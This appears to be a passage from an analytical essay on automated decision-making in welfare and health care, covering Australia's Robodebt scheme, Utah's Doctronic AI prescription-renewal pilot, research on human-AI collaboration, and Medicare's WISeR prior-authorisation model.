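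In 2020 the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts worth A$1.751 billion. It also settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation, and more than half of those paid received less than A$300, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The scheme cost the government A$565.2 million instead of saving it A$1.7 billion, according to Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal*. Holmes identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices, according to The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'*, and was confident that there had been other such tragedies.

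Some of the people who received refunds had probably under-reported their income and owed money, like the neighbour in the example. But the department had not established who they were or how much they owed, and the Royal Commission doubted that many of the real debts justified pursuing people years later.

Holding individuals to account took longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, as IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* reports. The *Inspector's Report into the National Anti-Corruption Commission's decision not to investigate referrals* (2024) examined that refusal, focusing mainly on what the anti-corruption commissioner had done after declaring a conflict of interest involving one of the six.

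A deputy commissioner of the National Anti-Corruption Commission led a full investigation from April 2025. In March 2026 the commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers during preparation of the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports its finding that, because of shortcomings in the departments, he failed to see that the advice was misleading. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to it were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

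A separate inquiry into breaches of the public service's code of conduct received 16 referrals, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. Parliament had to amend the law in 2024 to make clear that such an inquiry could cover former agency heads. The process was slow, but it found people who had known what was wrong. Robodebt was therefore not a responsibility gap, in which nobody has the knowledge or control needed to be fairly held responsible.

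### From the caseworker to the system designer

Thirteen years before Robodebt, Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described how computers were changing large public agencies. These agencies had relied on street-level bureaucrats, officials who deal directly with members of the public and have considerable discretion. In some fields those officials had disappeared, and system analysts and software designers had become the key people. In an update, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) contrast the resulting "system-level" bureaucracies with the older way of working, in which each case involved human judgement.

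Under Robodebt, the system's designers, rather than individual officers, decided what to do when a recipient failed to reply. An officer could have tried again or written to the employer, but the system averaged the annual income figure and raised a debt in every such case. That rule might have been a single line in a specification, but it determined the result for more people than any caseworker would meet in a career. The people affected could not explain their circumstances to whoever wrote it.

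The theory only partly fits Robodebt. Bovens and Zouridis thought that information technology had "virtually" perfected the implementation of the law, and worried about fairness in difficult cases. Robodebt got easy cases wrong, such as that of a person who had worked for half the year. Senior officials also had far more influence on the outcome than programmers, who did not choose the savings target or keep income averaging out of the Cabinet proposal. The officials were using the software to carry out a policy.

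The old caseworkers also had less discretion than the theory might suggest. An officer could decide how hard to look and what evidence to believe, but the law required her to use actual fortnightly income. If she had averaged income without other evidence, she too would have broken the law. The department mainly took fact-finding away from her.

### When automated benefits work

There is a good case for automating much of this administration. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the Royal Commission's view that automation, "when done well", can make services faster, cheaper and more accessible, and decisions more consistent and accurate.

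If employers sent the benefits agency each worker's actual pay every fortnight, software could apply the rule in the earlier example to a million people overnight and treat them all alike. Someone who earned A$300 would lose A$100 of benefit, and someone who earned nothing would lose none. A caseworker who repeated the calculation would add delay and occasional mistakes, and might be harsher on people she disliked. The decisions of the judges in the previous section varied with things unrelated to the defendant, and we have no reason to think welfare officers are immune to this. Correct payments would also spare people a demand years later for money they had already spent.

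Such a system works because the agency holds the fact on which entitlement legally depends, for the period that the law specifies. If entitlement depended on whether a claimant had a good reason for leaving her job, the payroll data would not show this and somebody would have to ask her. Robodebt used data that did not show the fact required by the statute.

A recipient can check a simple rule, which is another advantage it has over machine learning. Anyone who knew that the department had divided her annual pay by 26 could have found the mistake with a few payslips, but the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

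### Automation, the unlawful rule and the scale

The scheme's early history offers a rough test of whether automation caused the harm. In 2015 Human Services ran a pilot and a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax figure when a recipient did not reply. Extracts in Self Employed Australia include the Royal Commission's conclusion from the pilot that, at full scale, 60% of the planned reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Staff applying the unlawful rule would therefore also have raised false debts. The manual version had already reversed the burden of proof, a change that the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* attributes to automation.

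The department could also have automated the process without the averaging rule. Software could have found the mismatches and sent the letters, with pay records required before anyone raised a debt. The woman who worked for half the year would still have received a worrying letter and perhaps had some trouble over old payslips, but she would not have been given a false debt. The averaging rule was therefore the direct cause of the false debts, and automation alone is a poor explanation for them.

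In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the reviews its officers had previously completed in a year. If 60% of cases end in a doubtful debt, going from 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week raises the number of such debts from 12,000 a year to 12,000 a week. The larger scale probably also made the average case weaker, because officers had chosen the files with the strongest evidence, and the Royal Commission thought their reviews had probably already recovered most of the money overpaid in those years.

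These causes were connected, however. Applying the law correctly required fortnightly records that the department did not have and that staff would have had to collect. Averaging filled in the missing figures at no cost, which made full automation look possible and the savings look large. A lawful version would have had much less financial appeal. Even the unlawful version needed large numbers of temporary staff, because the online system worked so badly that people kept asking for help.

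Requiring a person's involvement would not have been enough, since people were involved throughout. Staff warned that the debts were wrong, tribunal members cancelled some of them, and lawyers advised that the method was unlawful. But none of them had the power to stop the next week's letters, and the people with that power wanted the savings.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies using automated decisions offer a clear route to review, explain the process in plain language and publish the rules for experts to examine. It also proposed a body to audit such systems and asked for genuine consultation with frontline staff. According to Services Australia, the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms better protect individual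 rights but do little about the structural sources of the risk.

General legislation has been slow to follow. Consultation on a legal framework ended in January 2025, and the government has not said when it will publish a draft. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and guarantee a right to review. The Vietnamese news outlet Tin Tức, in *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, describes these efforts and a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, that Robodebt could happen again. The centre cites a tool that sets the level of home care for older people. It often underestimates what they need, and the assessors who use it are not allowed to correct the result.

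## Prescription renewals in Utah: the doctor's clinical decision

Renewing a prescription means deciding whether a patient should keep taking a medicine. No document shows this, so whoever renews the prescription has to find out whether the drug still works, whether it is causing side effects, and whether the patient's health or other medicines have changed. American law reserves the decision for licensed professionals, but since around the start of 2026 Utah has been testing whether software can make it in routine cases.

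The software belongs to Doctronic, a New York company that runs a medical chatbot and offers video appointments with doctors. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily suspend particular rules so that a company can test a product the law would otherwise forbid. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed the 12-month agreement in October 2025. The pilot began in December, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, and the state announced it in January.

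### From the request to the pharmacy

The agreement lists 192 drugs, many of them for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It also includes contraceptives, blood thinners and ordinary painkillers such as ibuprofen. It leaves out injections, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. It can't start a new drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician.

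A patient opens a free account, proves her identity through an outside service and photographs the label or the pill bottle. The software checks that the name matches and looks her up in Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether she has noticed side effects. It also asks about her other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests the drug requires. It then compares her answers with clinical guidelines.

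If the system finds no problem, it approves the renewal. It passes the decision to a doctor when the case falls outside the guidelines, the information conflicts, or the patient may be having complications from the drug. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so the system only supports the doctor's decision. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor checks each renewal after it has gone out. From then on, doctors review a monthly sample of 5 to 10% of renewals. The decision becomes automated in the second phase, when the patient can collect the medicine before any doctor has looked at the case.

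Becker's Hospital Review gives a stricter version of the first phase, in which doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine before that class becomes autonomous. The difference matters for rare errors. If doctors found no serious error in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. If the 250 patients were instead spread evenly across the agreement's nine classes, each class would have about 28, and finding no errors among them would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 10%. Mistakes are also likely to do more harm in some classes than in others, for example with blood thinners than with vitamins.

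### What the pilot is meant to achieve

State officials told Politico that the pilot could lower costs, reduce missed medication and relieve overworked clinicians, especially in rural areas. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Margaret Busse, who heads the Utah Department of Commerce, says another aim is to give entrepreneurs a way forward when their use of AI conflicts with existing rules. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, a fee it describes as temporary. It might later charge for an annual membership or seek payment from insurers.

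In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle says that patients not taking their medicines as prescribed accounts for 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. He attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, a figure that includes people who can't afford the drug. A faster renewal helps someone whose prescription has run out and whose doctor is booked up for a month, but it does little for someone who can't afford the drug.

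The state and the company also describe the benefit to doctors differently. Busse said that automation would give them more time for complex cases, which would be augmentation. Adam Oskowitz, the company's other co-founder, described a future in which each doctor manages thousands more patients than today, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The software could serve either purpose, depending on how employers use the hours it saves.

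After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measures of it for later phases. The office had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories.

### Five months of results

In May 2026, the state published figures for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports them as percentages, restated below as counts per 100 requests.

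| | AI proposed renewal | AI escalated to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agreed | 66 | 19 |
| Reviewer disagreed | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 72 | 28 |

In the six disputed renewals, the reviewer wanted more information before renewal, such as a laboratory result. In the nine disputed escalations, the reviewer thought the system had been too cautious. The state's office said it welcomed caution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

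If the nine overcautious escalations could have been renewals, the reviewers would have renewed about 75 prescriptions and the system 72. They disagreed about 15 patients, even though these totals are close.

Fierce Healthcare reports a higher figure, with at least one of two doctors finding the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. If that means 97% of proposed renewals, it is about 70 of the 72. However, the second doctor reviewed cases in which the first had wanted more information, not the 66 renewals the first had approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer comparison would have two doctors review every case without seeing each other's answers. In slides for the medical licensing board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* says that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other.

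The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since started an independent evaluation. The reviewers also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a fainting spell, the reviewer would not have known about it either, and the case could have counted as an agreement.

Even with independent reviewers and complete information, agreement would mainly measure how well the system imitates doctors. Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing and her drug is making them worse. If the system and the doctor both renew the drug without ordering a kidney test, the case counts as a success. It counts as overcaution if the system asks for the test and the doctor thinks it unnecessary. The reviewers would have renewed about 75 of every 100 requests, so a program that approved every request would have agreed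 with them about 75% of the time.

Doctronic's earlier evidence also measures agreement with clinicians rather than patient outcomes. In a company study of 500 urgent-care cases, its system chose the same treatment plan as the clinician in 99.2%, although the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. To learn whether patients are better off, researchers would need to compare missed doses, side effects and hospital admissions between people who renew through Doctronic and similar people who renew in the usual way. Random assignment would be best, because people who choose a chatbot may be younger or healthier than those who call a doctor's office.

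The safety reports are mildly reassuring. In the three-month update, the state's office said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident, and that Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought these posed little danger to ordinary users. A doctor was still approving every renewal then, so the reports are little evidence of how safe the system would be without one.

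### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories had learned of the agreement only after the system was available to patients. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

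The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Its main argument was that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that it could cancel the pilot at any time, and that the board's role was only advisory. Physician review of every renewal can't justify the later phases, which were the point of the pilot. The American College of Physicians (ACP) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective.

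The two sides compared the system with different kinds of medical care. The board described a doctor who reassesses the patient at each renewal. Doctronic's proposal describes doctors who often renew a prescription without any contact with the patient, or who work through a standard set of questions. If the second description is closer to normal practice, the chatbot may ask more than the doctor's office would. Neither the board's letter nor the state's reply estimates how often doctors discover a problem at renewal, and without that estimate one can't judge how much safety is at stake.

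The patient's own doctor has one clear advantage: she has the patient's medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether to make access to the record a condition of the pilot, and compares the information available to Doctronic with what clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. The state's later slides list better requirements on records and continuity of care among its improvements to the pilot. The office has also set up a working group with the board.

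### Liability and widening scope

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised further concerns in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary for JAMA Health Forum. TechTarget reports that she finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient.

The agreement preserves an injured person's right to sue and requires Doctronic to protect the state against claims. Under it, the licensing authority will not discipline a clinician who relies on the AI and whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. In the later phases, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who had never seen the request. A patient who sued would have to establish whether that doctor, the company or somebody else owed her a duty of care, which is one way a responsibility gap can begin.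 Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a physician, and according to the state's slides, the terms have since changed to clarify liability.

Mello was also concerned about "scope creep", where a vendor could substantially change an AI system after an organisation has accepted it, without the scrutiny it received at the start. Pavelle has said that Doctronic hopes to add drugs, including some for diabetes, after the system has proved safe. The agreement lets the director of the state's AI office approve changes to the proposal in writing, after consulting the licensing division.

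The state has meanwhile widened its programme. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three pilots that the state announced on 5 October. One company, August AI, will also renew existing prescriptions. Another, Nolla Health, prescribes acne treatments to patients who have not had them before. These pilots have their own agreements, so they are not examples of a vendor quietly changing a product, but they show how quickly an exception for renewals led to one for new prescriptions. The state seems to have learned from the dispute, however, because Nolla met the licensing board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its prescription reviews.

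Doctronic's pilot has moved more slowly than its agreement allowed. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. In early November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had kept the programme but removed two drugs from the list. The federal Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

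### Whether a doctor's check adds accuracy

The board and the state disagreed about how long doctors should review renewals, but both treated the review as a safeguard. Evidence from other work is mixed on whether a doctor and an AI system together make fewer mistakes than the system alone. The evidence on judges who overrode a risk tool was also mixed.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI advice improved people's performance, including one on medical images and one in call centres. It also cites a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and co-authors in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances, because the radiologists combined the predictions poorly with their own information. Other studies suggest that the obvious remedies can fail. A more accurate AI can make the person and the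 AI less accurate together, as it did for the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment, and explaining the AI's advice does not seem to stop people relying on it too much.

Amin and colleagues offer a model of how advice can do harm even when the person is trying hard. In it, advice helps if the value of what the AI adds to the information the person already has is greater than the loss from using the advice badly. They focus on one common mistake, correlation neglect, in which a person treats two pieces of evidence as independent when they come partly from the same source.

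Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's usual blood pressure by averaging 20 readings. An AI system has averaged its own set of readings, two thirds of which are also in hers. She knows how many readings it used but not which ones, so she treats them all as new and combines the two averages, weighting each by its number of readings. This counts the shared readings twice. The table shows the expected squared error of each estimate, scaled so that a single reading's is 1,000.

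| AI's readings | Shared with the doctor | Doctor alone | AI alone | Both, counting shared readings twice | Both, counting each reading once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50.0 | 333.3 | 51.0 | 47.6 |
| 15 | 10 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 44.9 | 40.0 |
| 27 | 18 | 50.0 | 37.0 | 37.6 | 34.5 |

When the system has only three readings, the doctor does better to ignore it, because its advice adds just one new reading and makes her double-count two she already has. With 15 readings, the pair is more accurate than either alone. With 27, the system is slightly more accurate alone than with her, even though she has two readings it lacks. In this example, the system's advice starts to help at about 7 readings, and the system should decide alone above about 26.

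The second cut-off, the capability threshold for automation, exists because of the doctor's mistake. If she counted each reading once, she would make the best estimate in every row, and removing her would not improve accuracy. Amin and colleagues therefore conclude that automation eventually becomes the more accurate option if AI systems keep improving while people do not learn to use them better.

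The thresholds depend on how much of the AI's information the person already has. Amin and colleagues find that when this overlap is low, advice helps even a person who makes this mistake, until the system becomes good enough to decide alone. When the overlap is moderate, as in the table, advice from weak systems does harm, and advice from stronger ones helps. When it is high, advice never gives the best result, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the system alone as the system improves. They expect the overlap to stay roughly constant as systems improve if the AI draws on a fixed pool of sources, so an organisation could estimate it once for each kind of work.

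In Utah the overlap is probably high, because apart from her training, the reviewing doctor usually has only the information the chatbot collected. Her review would add more if she could see the patient's medical record or speak to the patient. Doctors asked for something new, such as a test result, in about six of every 100 requests, and a human check may be most useful in those cases. The model also leaves out the chance that a doctor will notice an obvious error, such as a misread label. Nobody can yet say whether Doctronic's system is above the threshold, because that depends on how often the system and the doctors are right, and the pilot has measured only how often they agree.

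### Which cases to automate

Doctors could decide some patients' renewals and leave the rest to an algorithm. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that deciding which cases to give to an algorithm can matter as much as the algorithm's average accuracy. An algorithm that is better than doctors overall may still be worse on some cases, and each case it handles gives a doctor more time for another.

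For example, a clinic might have 100 images to read and enough doctors' time for 100 readings. Eighty of the images are routine. On those, the algorithm is wrong 1% of the time and a doctor 4%. On the 20 hard images, the algorithm is wrong 16% of the time and a doctor 12%. If five doctors discuss a hard image together, they are wrong 6% of the time.

- If doctors read everything once, the clinic should expect 5.6 errors.
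- If the algorithm reads everything, it should expect 4.0.
- If the algorithm reads the routine images and one doctor reads each hard one, it should expect 3.2.
- If the clinic also uses the time it has saved to have five doctors read each hard image, it should expect 2.0.

Someone who compared only the averages would choose full automation and make twice as many errors as necessary.

Raghu and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage that can cause blindness. Several doctors had graded each image independently, so the researchers could estimate the effect of extra readings. The error rate was about 5.5% for doctors and 4% for the algorithm. It fell to about 3.5% when the researchers divided the images between the doctors and the algorithm.

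To divide the cases, they estimated how often the doctors and the algorithm would be wrong about each image. They subtracted the algorithm's expected error from the doctors' and gave the algorithm the images with the largest differences. They tried automating different shares of the cases to see which worked best. Even a crude version, using only the algorithm's uncertainty about its answer, did better than full automation.

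The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images. People who think a machine's mistake is worse than a doctor's, perhaps because it is harder to notice and correct, could therefore object to full automation but still accept it for these images, as long as the algorithm can identify them in advance. Even if they counted each machine error as ten human ones, the total for these images would be zero.

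Utah's pilot divides cases in a similar way, first by a list of permitted drugs and then by rules for escalation. Doctronic, under the state's supervision, now decides how much doubt justifies a closer look, a decision the patient's doctor used to make. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because reviewers had found some escalations overcautious.

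The agreement data are a poor guide to that adjustment, because the method of Raghu and colleagues requires error rates for both doctors and the algorithm. Scoring the system by its agreement with doctors means assuming that doctors are never wrong. On that assumption, the system could save time and money but could never be more accurate than a doctor for any patient.

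## Medical coverage in the United States: the insurer's decision to pay

In the United States, a doctor can decide that a patient needs a treatment, but an insurer often decides whether to pay for it. Under prior authorisation, the doctor sends the patient's records to the insurer before the treatment, and the insurer decides whether the medical need is great enough to justify paying. The insurer may have a person review the case, usually from the records alone, whereas the doctor has examined the patient. Software that takes over the review replaces the reviewer's judgement, and when it rejects a request, it can displace the doctor's judgement too.

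Medicare is the federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Members can choose traditional Medicare, where the government pays for each service, or Medicare Advantage, a private plan that the government funds. Private plans routinely use prior authorisation, but traditional Medicare rarely has, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026). Mary Langley, a retired Oklahoman, pays extra for traditional Medicare because she did not want to be "at the mercy of private insurance companies" (HPPR, *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose*, 2026). In January 2026, Oklahoma became one of six states where private companies use AI to review requests under traditional Medicare.

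### What the software may decide

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calls the programme the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It is due to run until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one technology company for each state. It covers 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators, some knee and neck operations, and skin substitutes for wounds that heal slowly. CMS left out emergencies and treatments where a delay could put the patient at substantial risk.

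A company compares each request with Medicare's existing coverage rules. Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), software alone may approve a request, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. So an approval can be an automated decision, but the software is supposed to provide only decision support for a refusal.

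CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the rest of the process. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician. She can also provide the treatment anyway, submit a bill that Medicare will deny, and appeal the denial. If she never asks for authorisation, the company reviews the bill after the treatment, and she may not get paid. Doctors who make at least ten requests and have 90% of them approved can earn an exemption.

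CMS chose the treatments and the coverage rules already existed, but the companies decide whether a patient's records prove that she meets a rule. If a rule covers an injection only after four weeks of other treatment, for example, one reviewer might accept a note that physiotherapy did not help, while another might insist on dates. A company can also refuse a request because of a technical error, so a refusal does not always mean that anyone thought the treatment unnecessary.

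### The waste that CMS wants to prevent

The treating doctor has a financial interest too. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, which gives doctors a reason to provide too many. CMS cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with little or no benefit. Unnecessary operations also injure people. A 2019 study cited by CMS estimated that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 early deaths. Mehmet Oz, who leads CMS, said the aim was "not to deny care" but to protect patients from unscrupulous doctors, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

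CMS already had some evidence that prior authorisation can save money safely. After it began requiring prior authorisation for a group of outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. In an earlier programme for non-emergency ambulance journeys, evaluators found no increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths.

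The evidence for adding AI is thinner and mostly concerns speed. In a pilot by Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, an automated tool processed 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time. Patients who clearly qualify are better off with immediate approval than waiting for a reviewer. Software can also apply the same documentation requirements to everyone. CMS cites a study in which a machine-learning model closely matched physicians' recommendations on spinal surgery, but the study measured agreement with physicians, so it has the same limits as the results from Utah's prescription pilot.

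Skin substitutes are the clearest spending problem. They accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on WISeR treatments in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Average spending per service had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. But CMS has separately changed how it pays for these products, which is expected to cut spending on them by 90%, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*. Changing the price can therefore address much of the largest spending problem without anyone judging individual patients.

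### What a refusal is worth

CMS pays the companies a share of the money that Medicare saves when they refuse a treatment. They earn nothing for an approval.

Suppose a company receives 10% of savings and refuses a treatment that costs $10,000. It earns $1,000 unless an appeal succeeds. If patients or doctors appeal 20% of refusals and win 80% of those appeals, 16% of refusals are reversed. Such a refusal then earns the company $840 on average, before penalties and the cost of the review.

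If 100 such refusals were all wrong, the company would still collect $84,000. Sixteen patients would get their treatment late, and the other 84 would go without or pay for it themselves. Eighty of those 84 would be left with the wrong decision because they never appealed, like the Australians who did not answer letters about their welfare debts.

The table shows how different contract terms would change the company's average gain from refusing instead of approving.

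| Contract term | Average gain per refusal |
|---|---|
| The company keeps its 10% even after a successful appeal | $1,000 |
| It loses the 10% after a successful appeal | $840 |
| It loses the 10%, and poor quality scores cut its pay by a tenth | $756 |
| It loses the 10%, and easier appeals double the share of refusals reversed | $680 |
| It loses the 10% and pays a $5,250 penalty for each reversal | $0 |
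| It receives the same fee for every request, whatever the answer | $0 |

Taking back the payment can't remove the incentive to refuse unless every refusal is reversed, because at worst the company earns what it would have earned by approving. The penalty has to be more than five times the fee because it applies to only 16 refusals in 100. A flat fee would instead make approving everything the cheapest policy for the company, because only refusals need a clinician. CMS would then have to pay for accuracy, measured by checking a random sample of approvals and refusals. The sample would also uncover wrongful refusals that nobody appealed.

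WISeR's actual rate is 25%. CMS first deducts the proportion of claims that Medicare's contractors were already refusing as medically unnecessary. If that proportion is 3%, a company earns $2,425 for refusing a $10,000 treatment, or $2,037 on average if 16% of refusals are reversed. The share of refusals reversed may be higher, because doctors can also resubmit requests without a formal appeal, and the company loses its payment if a resubmission succeeds within 120 days.

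CMS believes that the companies have no incentive to refuse requests improperly, according to DLA Piper (2026). CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* points out that a company receives only one payment per patient for a given treatment and bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission. That cost matters most for cheap treatments. At 25%, a company earns at most $100 by refusing a $400 injection, and paying a specialist to review resubmissions could easily use that up. The same review would barely reduce the gain from refusing a $10,000 implant.

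CMS also audits decisions and adjusts pay for accuracy and speed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, sued for the programme's records and found that low quality scores reduce pay by only 5 to 10%. Even with a 10% reduction, a company would earn more if lower standards increased the number of refusals it was paid for by more than about 11%. CMS can also withhold payment or end a contract, and those threats may matter more than the scores. CMS's own actuary nevertheless warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, which campaigns against the programme.

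### The first months of WISeR

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after WISeR's launch. From January to June 2026, use of the steroid injections in the six states fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and use of the other WISeR treatments fell by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that they found no significant change in the use of services that did not need authorisation. This makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.

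Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. A fall in use includes both refused treatments and those that doctors delayed or never requested. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, used to drive two and a half hours each way for an injection every quarter. He told KFF Health News, in an article that CBS News published, that he had made two trips for his latest injection and did not go when the clinic asked him to come a third time to fill in a form. If he has no more injections, the programme will record a saving whether or not he needed them.

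The records EFF obtained describe long delays, including one request that went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix Health, which handled requests for Washington, refused more requests than it approved. These numbers do not show how many refusals were wrong, since CMS had chosen treatments it thought doctors overused. CMS ordered Virtix to submit a plan to correct its performance.

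In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS a month before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Those approvals were fully automated but involved no assessment of the patients.

In May, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, concluded that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it, according to Fu in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*. Members of both chambers have introduced resolutions to repeal the programme. In a planning document from June 2025, CMS considered adding more urgent services, such as cancer treatment and air ambulances.

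### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A private insurer has a stronger incentive to refuse treatment than a WISeR company. A Medicare Advantage plan receives a set amount for each member, so refusing a $10,000 treatment saves it the full $10,000. CEPR, a research organisation that opposes WISeR, describes internal documents from a Senate investigation of these insurers. In one, from a March 2022 meeting, CVS recorded that the losses from reducing prior authorisation would be "too large to move forward".

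The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home, after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary naviHealth ran the tool, in federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the company relied on nH Predict instead of doctors' judgement to cut off payment for care. They also alleged that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denied that the tool made coverage decisions and described it as a guide to the care a patient might need.

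In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but let the families pursue the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. He was deciding only whether the case could continue, not whether the allegations were true.

If patients appeal 0.2% of refusals and win 90% of those appeals, appeals would reverse fewer than two refusals in 1,000 and so do little to restrain an insurer. Even if the 90% figure is correct, it does not show that 90% of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

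### Laws that reserve refusals to clinicians

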